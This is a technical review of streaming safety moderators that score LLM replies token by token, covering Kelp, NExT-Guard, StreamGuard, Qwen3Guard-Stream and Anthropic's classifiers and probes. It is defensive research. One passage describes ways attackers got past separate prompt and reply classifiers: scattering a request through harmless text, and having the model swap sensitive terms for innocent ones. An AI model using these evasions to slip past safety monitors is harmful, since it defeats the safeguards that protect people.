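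During training, a second classifier judges the whole reply from its last token, and a penalty encourages the token scores to agree with it. If $c_{\text{hol}}$ is the probability that the whole reply is harmful and $c_{\text{tok}}$ is the highest token score, the penalty is

$$L_{\text{logic}}=-\log\big(1-c_{\text{hol}}+c_{\text{hol}}\,c_{\text{tok}}\big).$$

With a whole-reply score $c_{\text{hol}}$ of 0.9 and a highest token score of 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. Raising the token score to 0.9 reduces the penalty to 0.09. The penalty works in only one direction, because it is zero whenever $c_{\text{hol}}$ is zero, even if some tokens have high scores. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the penalty raised the share of harmful replies caught from 92.4% to 97.2%, but lowered the share of harmless replies allowed through from 99.3% to 97.7%.

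In use, the monitor stops a reply once it has labeled $k$ tokens harmful. As $k$ increased, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Because the labeled tokens needn't be consecutive, long harmless replies have more chances to reach a fixed $k$.

Li, Sheng and colleagues also ran an ordinary classifier of the same size, trained on whole replies, after every token. It allowed only 63% of harmless replies through. The Streaming Content Monitor did much better because its training had prepared it for unfinished text.

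### Training without token labels

Kelp, a moderator from Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, reads hidden states from the model that is writing the reply. It adds about 20 million parameters and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Kelp first summarises the prompt, then keeps a running record $s_t$ of the evidence of harm. After each token, it computes a candidate record $\hat{s}_t$ from the new hidden state and the old record, and mixes the two:

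$$s'_t=(1-z_t)\odot s_{t-1}+z_t\odot\hat{s}_t.$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying component by component, and each component of $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The closer a component is to 1, the more the new evidence replaces the old record. The moderator then extrapolates slightly from the latest change in the record to help it anticipate rising risk.

Kelp learns from labels on whole replies. Its training treats the first ten tokens of every reply as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole reply. In between, it penalises abrupt changes in the score and any return from harmful to harmless. This suits replies that start harmless and turn harmful, but fits poorly when a reply is harmful from the first word.

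On replies to prompts from WildGuard, a safety dataset, these training rules raised Kelp's F1 from 0.51 to 0.83 when any token could trigger a stop. When only the last token's score counted, F1 rose from 0.84 to 0.85. A classifier that judges finished replies well can therefore still give too many false alarms, or miss too much harmful content, when it has to act on every token.

Kelp adds little delay. Writing 1,024 tokens took 23.1 seconds with it and 22.7 seconds without it. At that speed, the eight-token delay from averaging over 16 tokens would last less than a fifth of a second.

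Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use neither token labels nor a newly trained classifier. They start with a moderator that reads whole replies and use a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden states into features. They then look for features that respond more strongly to unsafe examples than to safe ones. For each example they record a feature's highest activation at any token, and give feature $j$ the score

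$$s_j=\frac{\mu^{(j)}_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu^{(j)}_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma^{(j)}_{\text{unsafe}}+\sigma^{(j)}_{\text{safe}}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of these activations and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. As an invented example, a feature that averages 5 on unsafe text and 1 on safe text, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, scores 2. If both standard deviations were 4, it would score only 0.5.

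NExT-Guard typically keeps the 32 highest-scoring features. At each new token, it multiplies each feature's activation by its score, adds the results, and stops the reply if the total exceeds a threshold. Features from layer 18 gave an F1 about 20 points higher than features from layer 9, which fits the earlier evidence that harm is easier to read after the early layers.

### Forecasting the rest of the reply

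StreamGuard, from Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, learns to estimate how harmful the finished reply is likely to be. For a request $x$ and an unfinished reply $y_{\leq t}$, the training target is the average score of $M$ possible endings:

$$\hat{v}_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{O}\big(x,\;y_{\leq t}\,\Vert\,\tilde{y}^{(m)}\big).$$

Each $\tilde{y}^{(m)}$ is an ending sampled from a language model, $\Vert$ joins it to the text so far, and $\mathcal{O}$ is a judge's harm score between 0 and 1. The main version uses 16 endings, four from each of four Llama and Qwen models. At the last token, the target is the label of the actual reply.

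If the judge scores 12 of the 16 endings as fully harmful and the others as harmless, StreamGuard's target is 0.75. Qwen3Guard-Stream's procedure would label the same text safe, because 75% is below its 85% threshold. If all 16 endings were fully harmful, StreamGuard's target would be 1, but Qwen3Guard-Stream's procedure would still label the text safe as long as the words so far were harmless. StreamGuard can therefore learn to stop a reply before any harmful text appears.

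The forecast depends on which models write the endings. StreamGuard stopped 93.8% of harmful replies by the end of the first harmful sentence when only Llama 3 8B wrote the endings, and 85.9% when only Qwen2.5 7B did. An opening looks safer if the model completing it often recovers and refuses. The forecast may therefore be wrong for a protected model that recovers more or less often than the models used in training.

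### Which moderator stops replies sooner?

The original papers measured speed in different ways, and their figures can't be converted into each other. The Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful replies after an average of 18% of their tokens, or about 75 words of a typical reply in its dataset. In about 86% of cases, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell inside the sentence that people had marked as the first harmful one.

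Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream on the same 813 harmful replies and required two alarms in a row from both. They counted a stop as on time if it came by the end of the first harmful sentence. The last column shows false alarms on harmless replies that contain alarming words. The two lower rows show versions of StreamGuard trained on the highest or lowest score among the sampled endings instead of the average.

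| Moderator, 8 billion parameters | On time | Late | Missed | Harmless replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, highest score | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, lowest score | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Training StreamGuard on the highest score stops more replies on time but raises false alarms by about half. Training it on the lowest score slightly reduces false alarms but lets far more harmful replies continue past the first harmful sentence.

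StreamGuard stopped about 22 more replies on time than Qwen3Guard-Stream. The two moderators have different base models and training data, so forecasting may not be the reason. Among smaller versions, the 3-billion-parameter StreamGuard stopped 92.4% on time, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped 91.0%. But the smaller StreamGuard raised more false alarms (6.0% versus 4.9%).

In 91% of the test replies, the first sentence was harmful, so the test provides little evidence about how moderators handle harm that appears later. It also counts a stop at the first token as on time, even if that token is harmless.

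Fang and colleagues tested whether streaming moderators stop a reply before it becomes harmful, using 300 replies in which people had marked the first harmful token. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to stop before that token, which Fang and colleagues attribute to a reliance on keywords. NExT-Guard's stopping positions were distributed more like the marked positions.

A moderator's stopping points can have the same overall spread as the points where harm begins, even if it stops each reply at the wrong place. For example, if harm begins 20% of the way through one reply and 60% through another, a moderator that stops the first at 60% and the second at 20% matches the spread perfectly. An early stop may be a good forecast, if the reply was about to become harmful, or a mistaken reaction to a word that only looked dangerous.

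Fang and colleagues also compared accuracy on three sets of replies. The table shows F1 scores for unsafe replies.

| Moderator | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | Aegis2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B | 59.8 | 83.4 | 80.4 | 74.5 |
| Kelp | 54.0 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 61.7 | 84.2 | 81.1 | 75.7 |
| NExT-Guard | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.9 | 84.3 |

NExT-Guard's lead comes almost entirely from SafeRLHF. On the other two sets, the four moderators average between 81.9 and 82.8. Fang and colleagues chose NExT-Guard's features using examples from public safety benchmarks, which may have brought its judgments closer to SafeRLHF's definition of unsafe.

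The Streaming Content Monitor had an F1 of 97 for harmful replies on its own test set, far above its scores here. Its training and test replies came from the same dataset, so it may also be slower to flag unfamiliar harmful replies.

### How much of the reply does a moderator need?

A streaming moderator can often stop a harmful reply near its start. The Streaming Content Monitor stopped about half of the harmful replies in its test within the first 10% of the reply, and more than 80% within the first 30%. But the moderator also reads the request, and many of these replies answer openly harmful requests, so the results don't show how much the reply itself contributed to the moderator's decisions.

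For plain requests, the reply may help a moderator little, since waiting for its first tokens barely improved the predictions of Li, Yang and colleagues. The reply is more useful when the prompt hides what the user wants, because the model may have to write out the hidden request before it can answer.

Harm is harder to detect in replies that include written reasoning. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected it within 128 tokens in about 67% of such cases. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the informal, unstructured way models reason.

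A system can also hold back the newest tokens to give the moderator time to react. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B and a buffer of 40 tokens. When the moderator raised an alarm, the system discarded the recent text and had the model try again, up to five times. On a set of mostly jailbreaks, the share of safe replies rose from 47.5% to 85.7% without written reasoning, and from 43.8% to 72.0% with it. The retries made users wait an average of 70 extra tokens without reasoning and 101 with it.

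### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's first published system of this kind used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both on synthetic examples written to follow a list of permitted and forbidden topics. At each token, the reply classifier predicted whether the complete reply would be harmful. As training went on, its prediction shifted from the current token's score to the highest score so far, because the system can't undo a decision to stop a reply.

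A version of the classifier for detecting chemical weapons content increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and compute use by 23.7%. In tests of an earlier version, an implementation error outside the classifier let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply, which briefly made one attack look far more successful than it was.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the separate prompt and reply classifiers. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the prompt classifier missed it. Another option was to have the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, so that the reply looked harmless to the reply classifier, which didn't receive the prompt.

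They replaced both with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the reply together with the prompt. Substituted terms are easier to recognise when the classifier also has the instruction to substitute them. Scattered requests often become detectable once the model starts combining the pieces in its reply.

### A probe that can change its score

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the two classifiers it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for a cheaper first check. They trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4, using all its layers. If $z_t$ is the probe's raw score at token $t$, training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

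$$\bar{z}_t=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15}z_{t-k}.$$

The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so the probe faces the problem of harmless openings. If the same opening appears equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges, ordinary training pushes the probability of harm there towards 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

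$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=16}^{T}w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar{z}_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=16}^{T}\exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}.$$

The label $y$ is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ turns the average score into a probability. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) grows as that probability moves away from the label. The temperature $\tau$ controls how heavily the loss weights the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1.

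Suppose an exchange has three average scores: −3, −2 and 4. The table shows the loss with equal weights and with the weights above.

| Weighting | If the exchange is harmful | If the exchange is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.73 | 1.40 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 4.00 |

In a harmful exchange, low scores during a harmless opening add almost nothing to the loss, as long as the probe gives a high score later. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm accounts for nearly all of the loss. This matches how the system is used, since one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

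In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window. It gives the newest scores the most weight and needs only one stored number.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to obtain harmful information about weapons. They set each classifier's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than a small language-model classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the results worse, and removing both made them worse still.

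An attack counted as stopped if the probe flagged it at any point in the reply, so the 1.4% is the share of attacks the probe never flagged. It doesn't measure how much harmful text the user could have read before a flag.

### Cost and robustness in production

The final system runs a probe on every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, it combines the two scores:

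$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

An alarm from the probe only triggers a second check, so the probe can have far more false alarms than a moderator that stops replies by itself. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%. If replies averaged 500 tokens, there would be about one false stop per million tokens even if every flag were false.

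The table compares the final system with its predecessors. An attack is high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Computing cost | High-risk attacks found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
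| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. The evidence that it is more robust is weaker, because the attack rates are based on only 13, 2, 5 and 1 discoveries. At the oldest system's rate, the 198,000 attempts against the newest one would have produced about four discoveries, so finding only one could partly be luck. The rewards and target questions also changed between tests. Still, in about 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

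### When hidden states are better than text

The clearest advantage of using hidden states is that it adds little computation, because the model has already produced them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter moderator needs about 8 billion.

Hidden states can also add information to a text-based moderator. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, the probe's scores agreed less with those of the Haiku-based classifier than two text-based classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the Haiku-based classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone, and worked better than combining the two text-based classifiers. The best weights were chosen on the same test data, which may slightly overstate the benefit of the combination, but equal weights did almost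 as well.

Hidden states by themselves gave better results than text in one test but not in another. On replies written by the model it monitored, Kelp had an F1 of 0.83 on WildGuard when any token could trigger a stop, compared with 0.77 for RoBERTa, a small text classifier. In Fang and colleagues' comparison on public datasets, Kelp scored slightly below the text-based Qwen3Guard-Stream. Other models had written those replies, so the hidden states may have been less informative than when a model processes its own text.

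Moderators that read hidden states are harder to move between models than those that read only text. Li, Wu and colleagues found that Kelp worked nearly as well on Qwen3-8B when they trained it on replies from the related Qwen3-14B, but noticeably worse when they trained it on replies from Llama-3.1-8B. A provider can place a text-based moderator beside any model, even one whose hidden states it can't access.
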